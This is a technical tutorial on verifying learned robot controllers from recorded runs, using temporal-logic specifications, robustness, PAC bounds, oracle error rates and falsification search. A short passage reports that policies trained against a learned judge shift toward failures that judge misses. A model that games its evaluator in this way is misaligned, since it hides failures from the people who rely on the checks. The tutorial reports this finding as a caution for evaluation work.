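# Checking learned controllers against reachability and temporal logic requirements from observed data, without a system model

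## What is being checked and what the checker can see

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that picks an action from what it senses. Engineers train such controllers by trial and error or from demonstrations, and use them to drive racing cars, robot arms and dexterous hands. Neither training method guarantees the behaviour the engineers wanted, as Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues point out in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), so someone has to check the trained controller before relying on it. The classical checking tools need equations for the machine and its surroundings. Often nobody has reliable equations, so the checker (a person or a program) must work from recorded behaviour.

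### The closed loop and its runs

The plant is the system that the controller drives. Together they form a closed loop, in which each one's output is the other's input. Requirements such as "never hit anyone" apply to the whole loop.

Many existing tools check only the network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification. Given a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, the tool checks whether any of those inputs produces an unsafe output. In the survey's example, an obstacle stands straight ahead of a robot, the inputs are all sensor readings within a noise bound of that scene, and the network must never choose "forward". Such tools are mature, partly because they don't model the environment. But a robot can still crash even if its policy passes at every step, because each action changes what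 the network senses next and small errors compound over a long run.

An invented example is a warehouse robot with a neural policy. Its plant is the chassis, the motors, the floor and the people walking around. The policy acts 10 times a second. A run (or trajectory) is one recorded execution from the start to the horizon, which for this robot is 20 seconds, or 200 steps. At each step the checker can record the robot's position, its speed and its distance to the nearest person. These observables add up to about 800 numbers per run. Floor grip sets the braking distance, but no sensor measures it, so two runs can begin with identical records and end differently. The robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people and must reach its dock within 20 seconds.

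To judge a run, the checker also needs a label oracle, which is anything that can determine whether a stated condition holds at a given moment or over a whole run. For the 0.5 m rule, a one-line comparison on the recorded distance is enough. For docking, the oracle might be a switch in the dock or a person watching the video. Oracles make mistakes, which can affect the verdict.

One way to describe all runs at once is the reachable set, the states that the closed loop can occupy at a given time. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, write it as

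R_t = { Φ(t; t₀, x₀, d) : x₀ ∈ X₀, d ∈ D }

Here X₀ is the set of allowed starting states, D is the set of possible disturbances (for the robot, mostly the ways people might walk), and Φ gives the state at time t that follows from one start and one disturbance. The reach tube is the union of the reachable sets over all times up to the horizon. If the robot's tube contains no state with a person closer than 0.5 m, the distance rule holds for every start in X₀. Docking is harder to check, because a tube that overlaps the dock shows only that some run reaches it. All runs reach the dock if, at some time, the entire reachable set lies inside it.

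### Requirements as formulas

Temporal logic removes the vagueness of requirements written in ordinary prose. Its smallest pieces are atomic propositions, yes-or-no statements about one moment, such as *near* (a person is closer than 0.5 m) or *docked*. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" and "implies", and adds operators for time: □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", U for "until". Read aloud, some formulas go like this:

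- □ ¬near: "at every step, nobody is closer than 0.5 m."
- ◇ docked: "now or at some later step, the robot is in its dock."
- ¬docked U clear: "the robot stays out of the dock until the dock is clear." The dock must also become clear at some point, or the formula fails.
- □◇ office1 ∧ □◇ office2: "the robot keeps coming back to both offices, forever." This one comes from Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

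LTL has no clock or units. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds both by putting time windows on the operators and replacing the propositions with comparisons on real-valued signals. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example ◇[0,100](d_goal < 10), which means that at some point in the next 100 seconds, the distance to the goal drops below 10 feet. It also gives □[0,∞] ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100), which means that two aircraft are never within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

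For the warehouse robot, let d be the distance to the nearest person in metres, and let g be a number, computed from position, that is zero or more exactly when the robot is inside its dock. The full requirement is then

φ = □[0,20](d ≥ 0.5) ∧ ◇[0,20](g ≥ 0)

An example requirement is "For the whole 20 seconds, nobody is closer than half a metre to the robot, and at some moment in that time the robot is in the dock." Because both parts compare numbers, the checker can also give a run a signed margin, called its robustness, instead of a yes or no.

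The second part of φ has a 20-second deadline, so the 200 steps of a run are enough to determine whether that run satisfies both parts. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties (a bad event never happens) from liveness properties (a good event eventually happens). One recorded run can refute a safety property, but no finite recording can refute a liveness property such as "the robot eventually docks", because the robot might dock after the recording stops.

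### Verification, statistical testing and falsification

A checker can try to prove that every run satisfies φ, which is verification in the strict sense. Model checking, for instance, explores all executions of a finite model and either confirms that φ holds or returns a counterexample.

In statistical testing, the checker samples runs and bounds how often they violate φ, which is a weaker goal than showing that no run does. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, present it as a less demanding alternative to exhaustive checking that covers a stated fraction of the system's behaviours. In the notation of Corso and colleagues, f turns a sequence of disturbances x into a run, and the checker bounds P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ φ}], the expected share of runs that violate φ when x follows some probability model.

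Falsification is a directed search for any x with f(x) ∉ φ. A falsifier for the warehouse robot might keep adjusting one pedestrian's path until the robot passes at 0.4 m. That single run refutes "the robot always keeps its distance", but it doesn't show how often such a pass happens in an ordinary week unless the search also tracks how likely each disturbance is. Manganaris and colleagues stress that a search that finds no violation gives the checker no guarantee. The search may have missed violations, which becomes more likely as the controller gets better and its failures rarer.

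### What the checker has access to

A checker that has the system's full equations can compute how whole sets of states evolve, so it can reason about runs that nobody has recorded. Elimelech and colleagues call this white-box verification and note that it remains limited to relatively simple or specially constrained systems, because the general reachability problem is undecidable. For the warehouse robot, the equations would have to cover tyre friction and how people walk.

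With a simulator that can be reset, the checker chooses the starting state and the disturbances, observes the result, then resets and tries something else. Most falsification uses this level of access. Some search algorithms also need to restart from any intermediate state and advance a single step. The simulator contains a model even if the checker never looks at it, and the findings hold for that model. For example, if every simulated floor has good grip, simulated driving will not reveal skidding on slippery floors.

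When the checker has only a log of recorded runs, it cannot generate more. *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) addresses this case, where a deployed system can be observed but not controlled. An earlier method by Younes and Simmons could guarantee an error bound chosen in advance because it could generate new runs from any state on demand. The algorithm by Sen and colleagues works from a fixed sample instead. It reports a p-value with each answer, which is the chance of reaching that answer if it were wrong, and returns "don't know" when the log contains too little evidence about the relevant states.

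"Black box" can mean either of these last two situations. Corso and colleagues use the term for a system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about, though the tester may still choose its inputs. Sen and colleagues use it only for systems that nobody can run on demand. A method built for the first setting may be useless in the second, where the checker has only a log and cannot try new inputs.

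The checker may have access to every weight in the controller's network and still have no reliable information about the environment in which the controller operates.

The logs also have to come from the closed loop being checked. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) points out that probabilistic guarantees refer to the distribution under which the data were collected, which is the wrong distribution if, for example, the runs date from exploratory driving before the controller existed. A year of logs from the warehouse robot's previous policy may help in fitting a model of the chassis, but those logs are not runs of the new closed loop.

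### Direct methods and surrogate methods

Having no equations at the outset does not mean never writing any down. Some methods fit a model along the way and others don't.

A direct method computes its verdict straight from the runs. It may count the runs that violate φ, or draw a set around the recorded end states and bound the probability that the end state of the next run falls outside it. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) frames data-driven reachability in the second way.

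A surrogate method first fits a predictive model to some of the runs. It then measures the model's errors on held-out calibration runs and widens the predictions enough to cover most of those errors. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* does this with a least-squares model and includes the measured error when it propagates sets of states forward. Suppose a surrogate predicts the warehouse robot's distance to the nearest person, and its largest error in a run is below 0.2 m for nearly all calibration runs. The checker can then require 0.7 m of predicted clearance instead of 0.5 m, and the true clearance will be at least 0.5 m except in the rare runs with a larger error.

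*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) argues that the coverage of surrogate-based methods degrades with model error, and that the polynomial sets common in direct methods scale poorly as the number of state variables grows. Calibration on fresh runs largely addresses the first problem, but a bad surrogate then produces margins so wide that the verdict is useless. That failure is at least visible. A surrogate also produces predictions for starting states that the log barely contains, and the calibration runs offer little support for those predictions.

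### Two kinds of claim

The stronger claim is "every run from this set satisfies φ". Writing ξ(x₀, d) for the run that begins at x₀ under disturbance d, and ⊨ for "satisfies":

for all x₀ ∈ X₀ and all d ∈ D: ξ(x₀, d) ⊨ φ

No probability appears in it. The weaker claim is "a new run from this distribution satisfies φ, except with probability ε, with confidence 1−δ". Let V be the violation probability, the chance that a new run breaks φ, and let N be the number of independent recorded runs. Then

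P^N( V ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where P^N means probability over the draw of all N runs. This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, and it has two layers. The inner one, ε, concerns the next run. The outer one, δ, concerns the bad luck of having collected an unrepresentative data set. When the object under test is an estimated reachable set, V is the chance that a new state falls outside it, and V changes with the data because the set does. When the test is simply whether runs satisfy a fixed φ, V is a fixed unknown number and the checker computes ε from the data.

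Suppose ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and a thousand teams each collect their own N runs and announce a 1% bound. On average, at most 50 of those bounds would be false. Even when the bound is true, a robot fleet making 1,000 trips a day could average ten failures a day. The bound also doesn't show where the failures occur. It would hold even if all the failures came from one corner that accounts for 1% of starts and where the robot always fails.

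A marginal guarantee is looser because it combines the two layers into a single average over data sets. Basic conformal prediction, the calibration technique which Lindemann and colleagues survey, gives this kind of guarantee. The coverage from a particular calibration set can be above or below the average. The notation in this literature is easy to confuse because Lindemann and colleagues write δ for the failure probability, while Dietrich and colleagues write β for the confidence parameter.

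### Why samples alone support only the weaker claim

Any finite log of successful runs is equally consistent with a second plant that behaves identically everywhere those runs went but fails in some small region they missed, so no analysis of the log can tell the two plants apart. Such a region is easy to miss. If one run in a thousand enters it, then 1,000 independent runs will all avoid it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. A single starting state can have probability zero, in which case no amount of random sampling will find it. But one violating run is enough to refute the stronger claim that every run succeeds.

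Dietrich and colleagues describe a PAC bound as the strongest guarantee achievable from trajectory data alone. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) explains the limitation geometrically: an estimated reachable set can miss almost no probability and still leave out a region far away from it. Without added structure, a bound on the missed probability therefore cannot rule out such a region.

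The added structure must come from outside the data. Liu and colleagues assume that nearby states move apart at a bounded rate L (a Lipschitz constant), that the set of initial states has no thin spikes, and that sampling leaves out no part of it. Other methods require a bound on the noise. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes strong guarantees over the whole state space as generally infeasible when such constants are unknown.

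Even when the constants are known, the number of samples needed can be very large. Liu and colleagues show that roughly (e^{LT}/r)ⁿ independent samples are enough to locate every part of the reachable set at time T to within a distance r, where n is the number of state variables, and that no estimator can do substantially better in the worst case. With four variables, halving r multiplies the number of samples by 16. A 20-second horizon multiplies it by about 3,000 if L is 0.1 per second, and by about 2 × 10¹⁷ if L is 0.5.

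## Writing the requirement and building the label oracle

The warehouse robot's formula φ started as an instruction like "keep away from people and get to the dock promptly". Turning that instruction into a precise formula takes several decisions, and each can change what counts as a violation, and therefore the verdict.

### From an instruction to a formula

The atomic propositions can only use quantities in the log. "Keep away from people" becomes a statement about the recorded distance d. The warehouse's operators may also want the robot not to startle anyone, but no recorded variable shows whether someone was startled, so that requirement can't go into the formula.

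Each proposition then needs a threshold. "Away" becomes d ≥ 0.5, and someone must decide where d is measured from. If the sensor sits 0.3 m inside the edge of the chassis, a real clearance of 0.5 m gives a raw reading of 0.8 m. For the dock, g is 0.1 minus the distance in metres from the robot to the dock's centre, so g ≥ 0 means the robot is within 10 cm of the centre.

"Promptly" becomes a time bound of 20 seconds. But ◇[0,20](g ≥ 0) also holds if the robot rolls through the dock and out again. If it has to stay there for 3 seconds, the formula should be

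◇[0,17] □[0,3](g ≥ 0)

A rule can also allow a brief approach, as long as the robot backs off:

□[0,15]((d < 1) → ◇[0,5](d ≥ 1))

This means "whenever someone is within a metre during the first 15 seconds, the distance is a metre or more again within 5 seconds." Joining the parts with "and" gives one verdict for the run, but it's worth also storing each part's verdict to show which part failed.

People are bad at spotting mistakes in such formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them trained in formal methods, whether given STL specifications guaranteed a win in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time. They did much worse on specifications that allowed a loss than on valid ones, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Rewriting the formulas in English or as decision trees made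 no significant difference. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), which tested people's understanding of LTL, found errors in all three question categories.

An easy precaution is to evaluate the formula on a few short, made-up runs whose correct verdicts are obvious. Some should be failures, because people overlook those. A run in which the robot rolls straight through the dock would expose the problem above.

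### Computing robustness by hand

A run's robustness follows from a few rules. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ from time t onwards:

- Predicate: ρ(f(x) ≥ c, t) = f(x_t) − c
- Not: ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- And: ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- Always: ρ(□[a,b] φ, t) = the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b
- Eventually: ρ(◇[a,b] φ, t) = the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b

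"Or" takes the larger value. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains that the two temporal rules apply "and" and "or" over time, so "always" is a chain of "and" and "eventually" is a chain of "or".

Take five steps, 0.1 seconds apart, and shorten both of φ's windows to 0.4 seconds:

| Time (s) | d (m) | d − 0.5 | g (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.35 |
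| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The distance part has robustness 0.20, the smallest value in its column. The docking part has robustness 0.05, the largest value in its column. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the run satisfies the formula with robustness 0.05. If d had dropped to 0.4 m at any step, the robustness would have been −0.1 and the run would have violated the formula, however well the robot docked.

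Positive robustness means the signal satisfies the requirement, and negative robustness means it violates it. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) calls this property soundness. A robustness of exactly zero is inconclusive. According to *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), the magnitude of the robustness is roughly how far the signal can shift before the verdict changes.

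That makes it possible to allow for measurement error. Suppose each distance reading can be off by 0.05 m, and the robot and a person can approach each other at up to 2 m/s. Between two readings 0.1 seconds apart, the distance could dip by at most another 0.10 m and recover. Together these come to 0.15 m, which is less than the distance margin of 0.20 m, so the distance verdict still holds. The docking margin is only 0.05 m, so an error of 0.05 m could put the robot on the edge of the tolerance.

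Units also affect robustness. If g were in centimetres, the docking margin would be 5 and the formula's robustness would rise to 0.20 for the same run. The verdict would stay the same, but comparing the robustness of the two parts would be meaningless.

### What a finite run can settle

A run of a certain length is enough to decide whether a formula with time bounds holds. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) defines the bound of a formula as the largest sum of nested upper time limits. For the back-off rule, the bound is 15 + 5 = 20 seconds, because someone could come near at second 15 and the robot would still have 5 seconds to respond. A 16-second recording might be too short to show whether the robot met the rule.

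The oracle can detect some violations before the run ends. If the robot passes within 0.4 m of someone at second 3, the run violates φ whatever the robot does later. Confirming a pass requires all 20 seconds, because the distance rule applies until the end.

If a requirement has no time bound, a recording may never be long enough to decide whether it holds. No recording can refute an unbounded "eventually dock" or confirm an unbounded "always keep 0.5 m away". For "keep returning to both offices forever", no recording can do either unless the checker knows something more about the system. Lindemann and colleagues therefore allow a third verdict, inconclusive, when the checker has seen only part of an execution.

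Runs that end early should be labeled by a rule chosen in advance. If a recording stops at second 12 because the robot hit a shelf, discarding it as incomplete removes a failure from the count. Counting every run that ends early as a violation is stricter, but it keeps an upper bound on the violation rate valid.

### Who or what gives the verdict

Once someone has written the code, an exact predicate on recorded signals takes almost no compute per run. It errs when the signals are wrong, and the temporal operators can turn a low error rate per step into a high one per run. Suppose a sensor falsely reads below 0.5 m at one step in a thousand, independently. Over 200 steps, "always" would fail on 18% of good runs. If the dock sensor gives a false "docked" reading equally often, "eventually" would pass 18% of the runs that never dock. Requiring several consecutive readings removes most such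 glitches, but it doesn't help when the sensor cannot detect a person at all.

A simulator flag reads the outcome from the simulator's own state, such as contact between two bodies. The main drawback is computing time. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports an average of about 13 minutes per scenario in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA also doesn't record how many pedestrians and other vehicles it actually placed in the scene, so a "no collision" flag could come from an empty street.

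Human judges can assess things that nobody has written as a formula, but their time is expensive. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that researchers typically compare robot policies on only 20 to 30 real-world trials. People also miss a larger share of violations when violations are rare, as they are with a good controller. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average.

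A majority vote doesn't fix this. If each of three reviewers independently catches 48.9% of violations, the majority catches 48.4%. In a separate field experiment by Epping and colleagues, it helped to give labellers practice feedback with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and to ask for probabilities instead of yes or no. People reviewing robot behaviour are doing a different task, but mixing known violations into their queue is easy and also measures how many they miss.

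Trained classifiers are far cheaper. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents a vision-language model that classifies a robot's attempt as a success or failure from a handful of video frames. It takes 0.26 seconds per attempt and costs about $0.19 in computing per 1,000 attempts. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, so that guessing scores 50%) was 95.2% on new recordings of a robot model it had trained on, but 78.2% on robots and labs outside its robot-specific training. Some videos don't show clearly whether the attempt succeeded. A person who labelled 200 robotics-community clips for Chen found 65 ambiguous.

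Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best averaged 77% balanced accuracy, and none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks where success depends on physical contact, such as fitting a peg fully into its hole. The researchers suspect, from an informal reading of one model's reasoning, that it counts an attempt as successful when the evidence is unclear. This is the worse kind of error for a safety check because it hides violations.

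Making the judge stricter can cause it to miss real successes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a case in which researchers tuned a judge's instructions and cut its false passes from 26.1% to 0% on a set of demonstration clips, but the judge then recognised only 68.8% of the real successes.

An exact predicate is the obvious choice when the recorded signals are enough to determine whether a run meets the requirement. A classifier makes sense when there are many runs that no predicate can label, with people mainly measuring the classifier's errors.

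### ROVER: a regulator who works from traces

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) combines human judgement with exact predicates. A regulator without access to the policy's internals writes safety rules in STL and weights each one by importance. Software then computes the robustness of every recorded run, so nobody has to watch them all.

The regulator gets three scores for each rule: the overall robustness across runs, the worst single value, and the average over violating runs only. The weighted sum of these scores is the safety score. If all three scores are large and negative, the designers should improve the policy. A worst value far below the average violation calls for a study of rare, severe failures.

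Sakano and colleagues tried this on a policy that drives in the video game Mario Kart and on another that steers a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. In the game, the regulators ranked the speed and track rules above the acceleration rule, which the policy already mostly obeyed. For the TurtleBot they put the rule about lingering near obstacles last. The designers changed the training rewards in response and retrained both policies. In simulation, the results were:

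| Rule | Runs satisfying it, before → after | Worst robustness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below 90 km/h | 30% → 83% | −12 → −10 |
| Kart: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% → 99% | −19 → −19 |
| Kart: don't accelerate until a sharp turn levels out | 87% → 95% | −2.14 → −2.14 |
| TurtleBot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% → 36% | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| TurtleBot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −1.66 → −0.88 |
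| TurtleBot: don't stay within 0.5 m of an obstacle for over 50 steps | 45% → 67% | −0.23 → −0.22 |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues' headline figure is 43.8, apparently because one caption mistakenly gives the gain on the sharp-turn rule as 53 points instead of 27. They also report a 27% improvement for the physical TurtleBot, but that figure matches the simulated result. For the physical robot, they describe a smoother path but give no satisfaction rate.

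Retraining improved the pass rates much more than it reduced the severity of the worst failures. The retrained kart obeyed the track rule in 99% of runs, but the remaining failure was as severe as the earlier ones, which a regulator who saw only the percentage would miss.

Five of the six rules start with an "always" that has no time limit, so "satisfied" can only mean that no violation appeared before the recording ended. The safety score also depends on units. Sakano and colleagues warn that robustness has no common scale across rules, so the weights have to correct for units as well as reflect importance. They leave rare events and coverage of possible situations to other methods. The kart policy, for instance, drove 100 times on one track under fixed conditions, so those runs give little evidence of how it would drive on other tracks.

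### How label errors change the bound

Let p be the true share of runs that violate the requirement. Suppose the oracle misses a share m of the violations and raises a false alarm on a share f of the good runs. The observed violation rate q is then

q = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

and, as long as m + f is below 1,

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

In *GroundedDream* (2026), the success classifier passed 24 of 224 failed robot attempts and rejected 8 of 276 successful ones, so m is 10.7% and f is 2.9%. The two kinds of error partly cancelled out, giving an observed failure rate of 41.6% against a true rate of 44.8%.

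For an upper bound on p, the checker can ignore false alarms because they only raise q, so p ≤ q/(1 − m). If q is at most 1%, then p is at most 1.25% when m is 20%, 2% when m is 50%, and 10% when m is 90%. When m is 99%, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. An oracle that never reports a violation gives q = 0 for every controller, however dangerous. So if m is unknown, the observed rate puts no limit on the true rate. Collecting more runs doesn't help, because they make the estimate of q more precise but give no information about m.

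Measuring m requires auditing a random sample of all runs, because reviewing only the runs that the oracle flagged would reveal false alarms but no missed violations. The audit needs a more reliable way to judge runs than the oracle, such as motion capture or several reviewers with every camera angle. If the oracle caught all 20 true violations in the sample, m is at most 14% with 95% confidence. If it caught all 59 of 59, m is at most 5% with the same confidence. If the bounds on m and q each hold with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

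Finding enough violations is difficult. If 1% of runs are violations, collecting 59 takes about 5,900 audited runs. Staging violations is quicker, but Navasardyan and colleagues caution that artificial failures can contain traces of how they were made, which a detector may learn to recognise. The measured m could then be too low.

Another option is to audit a random sample of the runs that passed. If 300 of them contain no violation, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of all passes are hidden violations. Adding this to an observed violation rate of at most 1% bounds the true rate at about 2%, without estimating m.

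Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built a test that accounts for the uncertainty left by a small audit. They designed it for AI judges of language models, but the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose a checker wants to show that p is below 5%, has 10,000 runs judged by a classifier with GroundedDream's error rates, and knows those rates only from the 500 audited attempts. A true rate of 5% would produce an observed rate of 7.2%. To keep the chance of wrongly approving the controller near 5%, the test requires an observed rate below about 5.6%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 3%. Nearly all of the gap between 7.2% and 5.6% comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate f, because most runs are good and f applies to every good run. Auditing more good runs would help far more here than judging another 10,000 runs with the classifier.

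*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when auditors' labels contain errors, the audit measures agreement with the auditors instead of correctness. This can be corrected if the auditors' error rates are known and their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's.

An audit also goes out of date when the controller changes. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a policy's remaining failures can shift towards those the judge misses as the policy improves. The paper cites an experiment in which training a policy against a learned judge raised task success by 10.2 points and wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own completion signal did not significantly raise those failures. A checker should therefore repeat the audit after retraining, and preferably use a different judge from the one that trained the policy.

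### When the same test gets different verdicts

A test that passes once can fail when repeated from the same start. Both verdicts may be correct if the robot behaved differently the second time. Judging the stored recording again distinguishes this case from an inconsistent oracle, since two different verdicts on the same recording can't both be correct.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes several reasons why the behaviour itself can vary. One of its systems, a robot arm, runs a policy that starts from random noise each time it picks actions. Another, a simulated mobile robot, varies because of the physics engine, message delays and its neural network's response time. The problem is common in driving simulators too. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz,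 McMinn and Shin, 2025) studied it in CARLA, where a third of the scenarios were potentially flaky, meaning that their outcome could change between runs. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), which reports that figure, lists simulator bugs and the rendering engine among the causes.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) runs each CARLA test five times and records how often each verdict occurs. These counts are worth keeping because under a majority vote, a start that fails two of its five runs would count as a pass, hiding an estimated 40% failure rate. Five repeats of 200 starts are not equivalent to 1,000 independent runs, however, because the repeats add little information about other starts. To bound the violation rate, it's simpler to draw a new start and new random conditions for every run and count each verdict once.

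Filtering out unstable tests can also bias the result. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that prioritizes tests on which two simulators agree. This helps engineers who want a reproducible failure to debug. But if a checker drops the disagreements before calculating a violation rate, it loses many borderline runs, some of which are real violations.

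When the instability comes from the oracle, m and f should include it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that the wording of an instruction alone can flip a vision-language judge's verdict, so the audit has to use the same wording and settings as the main test.

An oracle can also return "inconclusive" instead of pass or fail. *Automated Test Oracles for Flaky Cyber-Physical System Simulators* (Jodat, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2025) describes an oracle that predicts the verdict from a test's inputs, using rules learned from past tests. One example is that a car fails if it takes a bend of more than 64° at 100 km/h or faster. When no rule applies, the verdict is inconclusive and someone has to run the test. Inconsistent training labels changed the oracle's accuracy by about 4% on average. A cautious checker counts any remaining inconclusive verdicts as violations, so if 1% of runs fail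 and 2% are undecided, the observed violation rate is 3%.

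## Finding violations and bounding how often they occur

For a requirement that a finite run can settle, such as the warehouse robot's φ, the simplest complete check has six steps:

1. Search for runs that violate φ, in a simulator or in staged trials.
2. Fix the controller, usually by retraining it, and search again until violations become hard to find.
3. Freeze the controller. From here on, nobody changes its weights, its software or its settings.
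4. Draw fresh, independent runs, with random starts and disturbances in the proportions expected in real use.
5. Label each run pass or fail.
6. Convert the number of failures into an upper bound on the violation probability.

The first two steps improve the controller and the last three measure it. A checker with only a log can't search, but can still carry out steps 5 and 6 if the logged runs came from the frozen controller and nobody selected them for their outcomes.

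### Searching by minimizing robustness

Because robustness is a signed margin, a search can rank passing runs by how close they came to failing. Falsification then minimizes the robustness of the run ξ(x₀, d) over all initial states x₀ in X₀ and disturbances d in D, stopping at the first negative value.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example in which a benchmark car's speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The throttle and brake can vary continuously over 50 seconds, so the search chooses seven throttle values and three brake values and interpolates between them. Full throttle at only the first three points gives a top speed of 119.6 within the first 20 seconds, a robustness of about 0.4. Full throttle at all seven gives 120.2, which violates the requirement. Because it sets only these ten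 values, the search can't find a failure that needs a quick tap on the brake between two control points.

Simulators rarely supply gradients, and the nested minima and maxima in the robustness rules create kinks and local minima. Most falsifiers therefore use methods that need only the robustness value of each run. Some, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, vary the inputs that have scored lowest so far. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness of untried inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It simulates an input where a low value looks likely or the uncertainty is large, adds the result to the model, and repeats. This suits slow simulators, because choosing the next input takes little time compared with simulating it. But the model relies on similar inputs giving similar robustness, and Elimelech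 and colleagues warn that performance can drop significantly on complex requirements where this does not hold.

Combining requirements causes another problem for the warehouse robot. Its docking margin g can never exceed 0.1, and "and" takes the smaller margin, so the robustness of φ doesn't depend on the distance to people until one comes within 0.6 m. A search for near-collisions therefore couldn't use it to tell that a run at 0.7 m came closer than a run at 2 m. Searching on the distance rule alone avoids this.

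Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the optimizer with a language model. Their prompt contains the signal names, the inputs tried so far with their robustness, and the outputs when the margin was smallest. On 14 of 21 requirements from a falsification competition, this method needed fewer simulations on average than every competing tool. On six requirements, it typically found a violation on its first attempt, before it had any data. For example, a signal called "throttle" and a limit on "speed" make full throttle an obvious guess. The advantage should be smaller when failures come from quirks of a neural network that can't be guessed from the signal names.

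### A falsification study on a neural controller

Elimelech and colleagues tested a simulated car whose neural controller steers from small sensor images. They had trained the controller by reinforcement learning until its behaviour seemed to stop improving. They then compared eight methods of searching for a way to place three round obstacles on a winding track so that the car crashed, running each method 20 times. Five were versions of their own method, which keeps a tree of tested scenes, moves some of the obstacles in one scene, and re-simulates only the part of the run that the change affects.

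| Search method | Scenes tested before the first crash (average) | Controller calls (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimization | 123 | 7,901 |
| Tree search, no guidance | 135 | 7,192 |
| Tree search, most guidance | 89 | 4,524 |

The best search halved the number of scenes and cut controller calls by about 60%. The comparison covers one controller on one track. Bayesian optimization ran with a software package's default settings, and it minimized the distance to a collision because the researchers had no well-defined robustness function for this task.

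Random placement did fairly well because crashes weren't very rare. It needed 182 scenes on average, which implies that the car crashes in about 0.55% of random scenes. If a controller crashed in one scene in 100,000, random placement would need 100,000 scenes on average, and guidance would matter far more, provided that near misses help the search find real failures.

### Learning which conditions pass

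Some oracles return only "safe" or "unsafe", with no margin to guide a search. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, train a support vector machine on these labels to predict which operating conditions are safe. It computes a number H(θ) for each condition θ and predicts "safe" when H(θ) is positive and "unsafe" when it is negative, so the predicted boundary lies where H(θ) is zero.

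The method starts from a small set of labelled runs. It then picks the untested condition with the smallest |H(θ)|, gets its label from the oracle, retrains the classifier and repeats. It tests conditions near the boundary because their labels are expected to change the classifier most. To retrain less often, the researchers chose ten conditions at a time and penalized similar choices to spread the ten out.

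In the largest test, each condition consisted of four numbers: two unknown plant parameters, the starting position and the limit on the control input. A run passed if the system reached three target ranges at set times. The grid had 1.285 million possible conditions, and the method could test 500 of them, 50 chosen at random and then 45 batches of ten. The classifier mislabelled an average of 5.17% of the grid over 100 repetitions, compared with 9.16% when all 500 conditions were chosen at random.

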